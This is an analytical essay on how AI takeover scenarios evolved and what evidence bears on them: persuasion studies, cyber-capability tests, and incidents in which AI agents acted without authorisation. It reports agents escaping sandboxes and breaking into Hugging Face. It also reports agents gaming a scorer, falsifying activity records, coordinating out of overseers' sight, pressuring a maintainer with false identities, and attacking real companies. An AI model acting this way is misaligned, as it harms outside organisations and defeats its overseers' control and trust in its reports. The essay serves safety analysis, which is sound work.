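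In one scenario, which the survey labelled "Superintelligence" after Bostrom's book, a single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Each half of Christiano's *What failure looks like* provided another scenario. The other two were a war that AI made worse and the deliberate misuse of AI.

None of the five scenarios stood out. Each had a median estimate between 10% and 12.5%, and "other scenarios" had a median of 20%. Individual respondents disagreed sharply. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, yet 64% of them thought that at least three scenarios had no more than a 10% chance each. Respondents also weren't very confident in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

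The most relevant result for the change in the stories is that 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the sudden takeover since they entered the field. This fits the gradual-progress explanation, but Clarke and colleagues warned that respondents may instead have come to think other disasters would happen first. Suppose a researcher once gave the sudden takeover 60% and everything else 40%. She then realises she had overlooked wars and slow losses of control, which together seem as likely as everything on her old list. Her probability for the sudden takeover drops to 30%, although she hasn't changed her mind about how fast AI will improve.

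The survey also didn't ask about methods. A respondent who expected a sudden takeover might have imagined nanotechnology, stolen passwords or nothing in particular.

### More than one cause

The audience explanation has the most direct support, because MIRI asked for stories that ordinary scientists would find plausible. Yudkowsky and Soares later gave Sable's story a slow plot for a similar reason. But some writers who address outsiders still use nanotechnology. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a policy paper about how the US federal government could respond to AI threats, describes an AI that might make nanomachines to assassinate most human leaders at once. The machines would then defeat the armies and build data centres and power stations "like termites". The paper also describes cyberattacks, engineered pandemics and AI systems that slowly gather resources through the economy.

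Technical doubts influenced some people, including the materials scientist in 2013, but they don't explain everyone's choices. Yudkowsky told the diamondoid version in 2022, long after the forecasts of 2010 and 2015 had failed. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the detailed investigation of the laboratory work, came out in 2023, too late to have influenced Christiano or Gwern. The gradual-progress explanation fits these two better. Christiano expected a slow loss of control and didn't need nanotechnology, while Gwern wrote about a leap in ability and still used it.

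The stories probably changed for two reasons. By 2014, doubts about nanotechnology and about how outsiders reacted to it had already led people to look for alternatives. Language models later gave writers a reason to develop those alternatives in detail, since a story about an AI that writes code or impersonates people could start with a product readers had used.

### What institutions now look for

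Official reports rarely tell stories. They describe the danger through capabilities, which researchers can test one at a time. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) included offensive cyber skills among those that could help an AI undermine human control. The 2026 edition has a table of seven:

- agentic capabilities, such as planning and using tools
- deception
- theory of mind, the ability to work out what people believe and intend
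- situational awareness, such as knowing when a test is under way
- evading oversight
- persuasion
- making and maintaining copies of itself

None of these involves building or moving anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the table non-exhaustive and separately discusses cyberattacks as a way for an AI to stop people from regaining control. In the report, an AI's physical power comes mostly from where people deploy it. A system that runs part of an electricity grid can do much more damage than one that answers questions for a shop, even if the two are equally clever. On this account, the AI doesn't have to invent a way to act on the physical world, because somebody may connect it to physical systems.

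Other lists differ in the details. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds earning or seizing money and computing power, carrying out cyberattacks and doing AI research. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, used a definition of dangerous capabilities that also covers political strategy and developing or acquiring weapons.

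*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) extracted eight properties from six published accounts of how AI might escape control. Two concern how an AI could acquire the wrong motive: reward hacking, in which it gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted, and goal misgeneralisation, in which it learns a goal that only looked right during training. The other six are agency, autonomous replication, persuasion, self-preservation, situational awareness and strategic deception.

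Compared with Bostrom's 2014 list, the clearest omission from most of these lists is technology research, the superpower that was supposed to produce nanotechnology. Its omission doesn't mean that experts have ruled it out. An AI could escape its developer's control without being able to keep a power station running. Developers can also test a model for deception far more easily than for the ability to design a new kind of factory, which affects what the lists include. The six accounts that Uuk and colleagues used all date from 2022 to 2025, so they show what recent writers emphasise but can't show that the emphasis changed.

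### Could anything count against the claim?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that no evidence could refute Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. They mainly criticize the book's account of what AI systems will want. Yudkowsky and Soares expect current training methods to produce preferences very unlike ours, but Barnett and colleagues say this theory makes no definite prediction about any system weaker than a superintelligence.

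Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that anyone can explain away good behaviour this way. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but the idea is implausible without some specific reason to suspect her.

They don't discuss the move from nanotechnology to hacking, but a critic could extend the charge to it, arguing that whenever somebody objects to one method of takeover, proponents switch to another and keep the same conclusion. For example, if the proteins don't work, the AI breaks into computers instead, and if people secure the computers, it starts a religion.

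On If Anyone Builds It, the website of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares come close to accepting this description. They write that if people closed off the obvious channels, a superintelligence would find another, most likely one that nobody can anticipate today. They also doubt that the obvious channels would stay closed. If a country forbade its laboratories to make dangerous DNA, for instance, a laboratory elsewhere might accept the order for a high enough price. They conclude that, realistically, people can stop a rogue superintelligence only before somebody creates it. Their position is coherent, but it means that no improvement in the world's defences could count as much evidence against it.

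*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly calls it futile to try to anticipate how a superintelligence might escape our control. But it then names abilities that would make an escape more likely, including deception, persuasion, programming and cybersecurity. Researchers can measure these abilities even if they can't predict how an AI would combine them.

People usually defend changing the stories by saying that each one is only an example of a general claim, so ruling out one method doesn't disprove it. The claim is that an AI far more capable than people would have some way to overpower them. The 2013 exchange shows that people were reading the nanotechnology story this way before language models existed, so nobody invented the defence to explain away a failed prediction.

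Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum had a similar argument about motives when discussing *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. One complained that the essay should have answered the best version of the case instead of the book's version. The best version, this reader said, needs only an AI whose goals differ from ours, not an alien one. Another replied that improving someone's argument can turn it into a different argument, which the original authors would reject. Likewise, a defender who keeps replacing the steps in a takeover scenario is at some point defending a new theory, and should say so.

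The charge of untestability also applies to some optimists. Someone who expects AI to become enormously capable and remain harmless may predict the same events for years as someone who expects a sudden betrayal at the end, so neither can cite those years as evidence. An untestable forecast can still be true, but nobody should be very confident in it without good support from elsewhere.

### When a new example should lower confidence

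Replacing an example doesn't weaken an argument when the new example requires no larger assumptions and the old one was never the main reason to believe the claim. If a locksmith warns that a burglar could get in through your kitchen window, and you put bars on it, he can point to the back door instead. His general warning is as good as before, because back doors are an ordinary way into a house. But if you then secure the door, the chimney and the cellar, and he starts talking about tunnels, you can reasonably feel safer.

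A simple calculation shows how failed examples add up. Suppose a reader is undecided between two views. On one, workable takeover routes are common, and any route that a clever writer proposes has a 30% chance of surviving expert scrutiny. On the other, they are rare, and the chance is 2%. She considers the views equally likely, and then experts show that five routes in a row are impossible. The probability that workable routes are common is now

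0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.98⁵) ≈ 0.168 / (0.168 + 0.904) ≈ 0.16

so it has fallen from 50% to about 16%. This assumes that the routes fail for separate reasons. Five stories that depend on the same impossible reaction count as little more than one failure. The calculation also applies only to routes that somebody has refuted. Nobody has shown that molecular nanotechnology is impossible, and writers dropped it partly for the sake of their readers, so the loss of confidence here should be much smaller.

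Changing the stories should still weaken the argument somewhat. Yudkowsky had presented the diamondoid bacteria as a lower bound on what an AI could do. If the chemistry turns out to be much harder than he thought, anyone who relied on that bound has less support for their view, even if an AI could use a virus instead. Each step in the newer routes is easier to believe, but together the steps take months or years, during which people can notice and respond. Anyone who expected a takeover without warning because of the week-long version now has less reason to expect that.

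Barnett and colleagues argue that AI systems won't jump from powerless to unstoppable. They compare a middling AI to Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which can't conquer the world. If they are right, some systems should misbehave and fail before any could succeed, and developers should learn from the failures. The takeover argument would be weaker if a long run of increasingly capable systems had real opportunities to seize money or computing power and didn't take them, though this would count for less if the systems could tell that someone was watching. The argument would also be weaker if defenders with AI tools kept catching attackers who had them, or if governments regularly withdrew AI from important jobs without much disruption.

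Other observations would support the takeover argument, because people could recognise them as steps towards a takeover without knowing its exact route. An unauthorised copy of an AI might keep running for months after people started hunting for it, and pay for its own computers. An AI might hire a dozen strangers to complete a physical project that none of them understood. Or a government might find that it couldn't switch off a system that had already done serious harm, because hospitals and banks depended on it.

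A prediction supports an argument only if people who reject the argument would have expected something different. One participant in the Forum discussion made this point about reward hacking, which some readers think Yudkowsky foresaw. In a simulation from 1998, researchers rewarded a learning program for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. Engineers with no interest in AI takeover already knew that such programs exploit flaws in their rewards, so further examples do little to settle the dispute. An AI that survived a determined search for months would be much stronger evidence, because most sceptics expect people to find it and shut it down.

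## Can AI systems persuade people as well as the newer stories need?

The newer stories involve three kinds of persuasion. In the account of gradual disempowerment, AI gives governments and companies better ways to sway whole populations. When an AI instead works through hired or deceived helpers, it has to get one person to do one thing, such as mix the contents of some vials. *AI 2027* depends on cabinet officials and generals continuing to trust the same AI for years. People who are good at one kind are rarely good at the others, and the same may be true of AI.

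Yudkowsky's AI-box games did little to settle this question. Researchers have since tested AI persuasion on tens of thousands of people, though they mostly tested the kind of persuasion advertisers do.

### Nine minutes with a chatbot

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these tests, with 76,977 UK adults recruited through a survey website. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one of 19 language models, then rated their agreement again. The model was instructed to argue for a particular side of one of 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards.

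The average effect was 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would achieve 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. Participants who only read a 200-word message by the same model moved considerably less than those who had a conversation with it.

Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but trained differently in the final stages, were 3.5 points apart. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Giving it information about the participant, which an AI in a takeover story might use to find each person's secret weakness, added less than one point. But the models knew only a person's opinions and some details such as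 age and party, much less than an AI could learn from a stolen phone.

Fact-checking rated only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims as accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Lying doesn't seem to have helped, since a model told to invent evidence was no more persuasive than one told to use real evidence.

Hackenburg and colleagues also took a small, freely available model and added a second program that chose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. The result is worrying because propagandists could do the same, but it counts against a story in which one AI has powers of persuasion that nobody else can match.

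### Against debaters and fundraisers

A shift of 9 points is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could achieve. Some of the same researchers therefore set up a contest between AI and expert humans. They were based mainly at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was human. Most of the conversations were about ten British policy questions.

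The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the questions, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The table shows each group's effect on opinions, compared with a non-political chat, and how much larger the AI systems' effect was.

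| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, the debaters spent eight hours using a tool that showed them which of their conversations had worked and what the AI would have written at any point. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement at persuading people was small enough to be due to chance. No individual in any group did better than the AI average by more than chance would explain.

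The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, its conversations contained about 12 checkable claims instead of 37, and it tied with the coached debaters. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. Whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no connection with how much of what the partner said was inaccurate.

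This is an impressive result for the AI, but it might not carry over to a meeting or a phone call, where nobody can absorb 300 words in a second. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and a friend or a family doctor might do better than a world champion. The software also stopped the human side from pasting in prepared answers.

In the final experiment, participants could give some of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from the same firm, which had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, competed with an AI to persuade them to donate. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. This threefold difference is large, but participants could lose at most £1.

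### What a few points mean

An average shift of 10 points could mean that everybody moves 10 points, or that one person in five moves 50 and the rest don't move. A 10-point shift changes which side someone is on only if it crosses the midpoint, so a person who goes from 45 to 55 now supports the policy, but one who goes from 20 to 30 still opposes it. In the contest with the debaters and canvassers, 48% of those who began as opponents supported the policy after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with a person. These people had changed their answer on a form, which required no sacrifice from them.

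*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such conversations change what people do. AI systems asked people to sign real petitions, which meant going to another website and entering a name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes made them 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign.

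But an AI's effect on opinions had almost no correlation with its effect on signatures (0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment). Packing a conversation with information was the most effective way to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures. Opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. So the size of a shift in opinion is not a reliable guide to how many people will act. An AI may find it easier to get sympathisers to act than to convert opponents, which would suit one that needed a few willing helpers more than one that needed everybody's consent.

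The effects also fade. In one of the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42% of the shift remained a month later. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues re-surveyed 2,782 people from the later contest about the policies they had discussed. After five to ten months, the AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. People who had been asked to donate received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and the earlier conversation made no detectable difference to what they gave. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance.

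Reach is a further limit. Suppose that an AI gets one voter in 50 to sit through such a conversation. Averaged over all voters, opinion moves by

12.9 / 50 ≈ 0.26 points

on the day, and by 1.9 / 50 ≈ 0.04 points some months later. Very few elections are that close, and the other side can use AI too.

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reached a similar conclusion from real elections. They argued that politicians' willingness to lie and break norms had mattered far more in the 2024 elections than generative AI, which many commentators had predicted would do serious damage. They also pointed out that mass persuasion is difficult with any tool, and that a persuader has to compete for attention with everything else people could be reading or watching.

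Their argument is convincing for a campaign that sends messages to strangers, but weaker for an AI that people already consult. More than 700 million people use ChatGPT every week, and they start the conversations themselves. An AI in that position would already have an audience, but it would have to slant its answers without any user or its developer noticing.

### One person and one favour

An AI that needs only one helper doesn't have to persuade the average person, because it can approach many people and use whoever agrees. Experiments on volunteers are a poor guide to how that would go, but in July 2026 an AI agent tried something similar without being asked.

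AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. The testers gave the agents access to the open internet, switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

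In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used false identities to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts. The maintainer saw something was wrong and refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and said it had never seen this kind of risk appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

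The agent was trying to finish its exercise, and nothing suggests that it wanted power. Some runs contained a mistake that led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. AISI could not tell how far the agent understood that the people were real. The case is still good evidence that a current model may try social engineering on its own initiative. One refusal is weak evidence for or against its ability to succeed, but AISI warned that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agent from succeeding.

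A maintainer is also a hard target, because checking strangers' code is part of the job. The person who mixes the vials in Yudkowsky's story has no such duty, and the AI can choose anybody. Suppose that each person it approaches has a 2% chance of agreeing. After 50 attempts, the chance that at least one has agreed is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

or nearly two in three. But suppose also that one person in ten finds the request suspicious and reports it. The chance that nobody has reported it after 50 attempts is 0.9⁵⁰, about half of 1%. An ordinary fraudster can live with that, since most reports lead nowhere. An AI whose plan depends on secrecy can't be so relaxed.

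The AI would therefore do best to pay someone to run an errand that doesn't look suspicious, and current models could surely handle the correspondence. Persuading people gets harder as the request gets stranger and as more people have to keep quiet about it.

### Keeping somebody's trust

In *AI 2027*, officials place lasting trust in Agent-5, which is the kind of influence that researchers have studied least. *When LLMs Manipulate* (October 2026) argues that existing tests mainly assess what a model writes, with comparatively little focus on users' trust and compliance or on whether a change in behaviour lasts.

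Lasting influence is probably harder to achieve than a quick success. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than is commonly supposed, because they compare what they hear with what they already believe and learn whom to trust. If he is right, experiments with a single conversation may exaggerate AI's influence, because participants have no time to discover that the AI is unreliable.

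*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI and could change their answers. For some participants, the AI argued for the right answer in each of the first four conversations, and for others it always argued for the wrong one. Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation in only some of the experiments.

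Participants who learned the correct answers followed an AI with a good record 67% of the time and one with a bad record 21% of the time. Participants who didn't learn them couldn't tell the two apart, and an AI that had been wrong every time still persuaded them 48% of the time. Mercier says people can be vigilant, but these participants had to be shown the answers first.

An official doesn't always have that help. A minister who follows an AI's budget advice will see within a year or two how it turned out. But if the AI reports that a rival country is secretly building a new weapon, the minister may never find out whether that was true. Agent-5 makes that kind of claim, and because most of its other advice is excellent, the officials trust it more after checking what they can.

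One result in the first experiment resembles this pattern. An AI that had been right four times argued for a wrong answer in its last conversation with each of 24 participants, and it moved them strongly towards that answer. A later experiment found that a good record helped an AI more than it helped a human adviser. But the last question in the first experiment was the one each participant had felt least sure about. The participants were also students solving two-choice puzzles that a similar group had got right only 47% of the time, so few of them had much knowledge to help them resist.

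Five conversations of up to five minutes are very different from two years in government. Officials have staff, political opponents and foreign allies who may see things differently, and a journalist could make a career by showing that an AI was manipulating the cabinet. These checks would protect a country well if those people used different sources, but much less well if they all asked the same AI, or several AIs that had agreed to cooperate, as in *AI 2027*.

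The changes in opinion fade over several months, but this is also less reassuring here than it is for an election, because an adviser who is present every day can make the case again before the effect wears off. Nobody has shown that repeated conversations with an AI add up in this way, and Hackenburg and colleagues list it as something to test.

Warnings may help a little. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short notice explaining that a chatbot can have motives beyond accuracy. One version also told people which side the AI was instructed to argue for. In a takeover scenario, nobody could write that version, because nobody would know what the AI was trying to achieve.

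### Is persuasion worth tracking?

Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for persuasion, one of their eight properties, as "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the size of the danger. Three of the authors scored each study on whether it measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole ability and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. A study that earned "reasonable" on most of these criteria counted as strong evidence, and one that mostly earned "proceed with caution" counted as weak.

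Their rating for persuasion rests on two studies, each rated "proceed with caution" on all three questions. One was a randomised trial of how persuasive a model was in controlled conversations. The other tested whether models could steer people working under time pressure towards bad decisions. Neither is by Hackenburg's teams, and the assessment covers only models available up to mid-2025. The contests with debaters and canvassers are stronger evidence that AI can change opinions, but they still used paid volunteers in short conversations, so they do little to answer the question about life outside the experiment.

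OpenAI had meanwhile decided to give persuasion less prominence in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company looks for before it releases a model. In the first version, from late 2023, OpenAI tracked four categories of risk, including persuasion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), revised that April, has three tracked categories and leaves persuasion out.

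OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its written rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the new framework covers an ability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. A change of opinion that mostly wears off within a year does not fit the last criterion well, which may partly explain why OpenAI handles persuasion outside the framework. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

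The decision is weak evidence about how persuasive the models are, since the company was choosing where to deal with the risk. It also came before the contests in which AI beat the debaters. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi called the removal of persuasion the one big change he was definitely not okay with, and he thought other laboratories should be adding it to their own frameworks.

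OpenAI's approach is reasonable for an election, because the people most likely to misuse a chatbot are customers, and a company can set rules for customers and close their accounts. It fits a takeover much less well, because the threat there is the AI itself. In AISI's July test, no customer had asked the agent to deceive the maintainer.

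## Can AI systems break into computers and gain money as the newer stories need?

In the newer stories, an AI either escapes its developer's control by breaking into computers, as Clippy and Sable do, or becomes so useful that people give it money and authority, as they do with Agent-5. Security researchers can directly test whether AI systems can break into computers, and in 2026 AI agents carried out several break-ins that nobody had asked for. There is less evidence about whether AI systems can gain money.

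### A simulated company network

AISI built a practice target called "The Last Ones" to see whether an AI could carry out a long attack alone. It imitates a company network of about 20 computers. The attacker starts inside the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the practice network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3. The later version was also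 the first model to complete a second practice network, which includes the kind of computers that run industrial machinery, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

In a long attack, a model that is slightly more reliable at each step can finish twice as often. If every step had the same chance of success, a model that finished 3 times in 10 would need to succeed at about 96.3% of its steps, and one that finished 6 times in 10 would need about 98.4%. With only ten attempts each, though, some of the difference between the models may be luck.

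Practice networks are also easier than most real ones. Nobody is defending them, they have no defensive software, and the attacker pays no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks after someone had let it in, but could not say how it would do against good defences. Suppose that defenders had a 5% chance of noticing each step and always threw the attacker out when they did. A model that finishes 60% of its attempts on an undefended network would then finish about

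0.6 × 0.95³² ≈ 0.12

or 12% of them. A careful attacker might do better by making less noise, and a careless company might notice nothing at all.

AISI's hacking tests are becoming too easy for the newest models. AISI measures the longest hacking task that a model can complete 80% of the time, with length counted in hours of expert work. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded even the faster trend. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks, which take experts between 8 and 12 hours, on every attempt, so the test can no longer measure the limit of its ability.

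Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, are not far behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two of these models with the leading closed models, which people can use only through their developers, and put the overall gap at four to seven months. The better of the two, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026 and got about as far through The Last Ones as a closed model released less than seven months earlier.

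This matters for takeover stories because an open-weight model doesn't have to escape. People copy it to computers that its developer cannot reach, and they can remove its safeguards. Somebody still has to start it running, though, and that person can usually stop it. The short gap also makes it less likely that one AI will have hacking skills that nobody else can match, because defenders, rival companies and criminals should all have something similar within months.

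### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for other people to use, without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent must break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. To reach Hugging Face, the agents got out of their separate sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access.

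Two first-hand accounts appeared on 26 August. One was OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other was *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two of whom were on the staff of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and one at the safety group Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part.

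The trouble began with tasks that could not be solved. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and nearly all the tasks discussed on the board were among these. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read a paper describing the tasks and believed the automatic scorer would reject flags obtained that way, so they spent the next few days trying to fool it.

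The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Over several days, agents ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained some private data and the login details for its messaging platform. They then turned back to OpenAI's network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to a group of linked computers used for research. OpenAI said its customers' data was not affected. The agents gained nothing on the test, because the version OpenAI used never checked how they had obtained the flag.

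Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's data. In August, OpenAI still described looking up solutions as a main cause, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed mostly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked. On either account, they were trying to pass a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously.

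That is only partly reassuring, because power is useful for almost any goal, and these agents attacked a company in pursuit of a test score. OpenAI also found that some agents had stopped working on their own exercises and were collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group. Some recognised that the attack was probably unauthorised and still took part. When one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

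### Working together, and hiding it

In several newer stories, AI systems must cooperate secretly, as the American and Chinese systems do in *AI 2027*. The Hugging Face agents cooperated more than their makers expected. One of them handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and other agents delegated parts of their work in turn. Some deliberately risked failing their own exercise to learn something for the other agents.

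The agents also got in one another's way. One agent's programs blocked another group's work and kept running after the group asked that agent to pause. This happened even though the agents had an unusually good reason to cooperate, since they were all trying to fool the same scorer. Two systems with different goals, built by rival countries, would have to decide whether to trust each other and what each would gain from cooperating.

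The agents were much worse at hiding. They tried to change their activity records, and in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, they had falsified some of the recorded output. Greenblatt (2026) described these falsifications as small tests that anyone could easily notice. The agents also tried to alter earlier records, but he and his colleagues did not see them succeed in changing the originals. The agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer, and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

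OpenAI nevertheless took a long time to understand what was happening. An agent left the first message for others on 12 May, during training, and an internal team saw some of this activity later that month. On 4 July the agents overloaded a shared service and it stopped working. Security staff rebuilt it, which wiped the agents' message board, but they didn't know what the board was for. By 8 July the agents had made a new one. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI's alarm went off three days later, 68 days after the first message. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described a series of warnings that the company had missed or failed to act on.

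OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test. It says in its technical report that the protections on its public products would have recognised the incident as unsafe. The outside investigators could not confirm this because their agreement with the company excluded safeguards. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used AI assistants, which they called "often-unreliable", to help read about 1,300 very long transcripts. The exact counts are therefore less reliable than the overall picture.

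OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, used the same phrase and thought it might be the last one we get. The incident shows that a group of agents can break into a well-known technology company while pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with power. It is harder to know whether there will be more warnings. Anthropic had already had some that nobody had noticed.

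### Real companies, mistaken for practice targets

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that its models had reached the internet. It found six runs in which they had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had instructions to find a hidden flag on another computer. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the tests.

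In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose website had the same name as the fictional target. It obtained passwords and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real records. In all four, it eventually recognised that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two, it decided that the company must be part of the exercise.

In another run, Mythos 5 put malicious software on a public website, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers. One belonged to a security company that routinely checks new software, and Mythos 5 used passwords from that computer to get further into the company's systems. Early on, it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but it convinced itself that its environment was simulated, partly because the year shown on the computers was 2026.

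The last model, which Anthropic had not released, scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after working out that the system was real. Anthropic said this was consistent with newer models behaving better, but warned that three unrelated incidents were too few to prove that.

Anthropic attributes the episode mainly to the way people set up the tests, a conclusion that suits its interests as a company that sells the models. The evidence partly supports this, since a person told that everything they could reach was simulated might also have attacked the wrong company. But the setup doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising its mistake, and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 should not have gone to the lengths it did.

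The incidents are better evidence of weak defences than of the models' skill. The models used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything. The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't discover them until late July. Clippy and Sable exploit flaws in the world's software, but an AI might gain a first foothold just by finding a company with a weak password and nobody monitoring its systems.

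### Keeping a foothold

A foothold on other computers is useful only if the AI can keep it. The Hugging Face agents gained control of other people's computers, but they still depended on test runs that OpenAI had started. Activity on their message board fell sharply after many of the runs ended on 12 July. When OpenAI understood what had happened, it began stopping the runs and quarantined the main model's weights, the numerical settings a copy would need to run. An AI that had copied itself elsewhere could have kept running. In Anthropic's cases, no model tried to copy itself to outside computers.

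To keep running without its developer, an AI would have to obtain its weights, find computers to run them on, install a working copy and stop people from removing it. AISI tests these skills separately with a set of tasks called RepliBench. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud company.

Models have improved rapidly at such tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 task groups. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models available by summer 2025 succeeded more than 60%. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that the leading models did best at getting money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new computers and keep their access.

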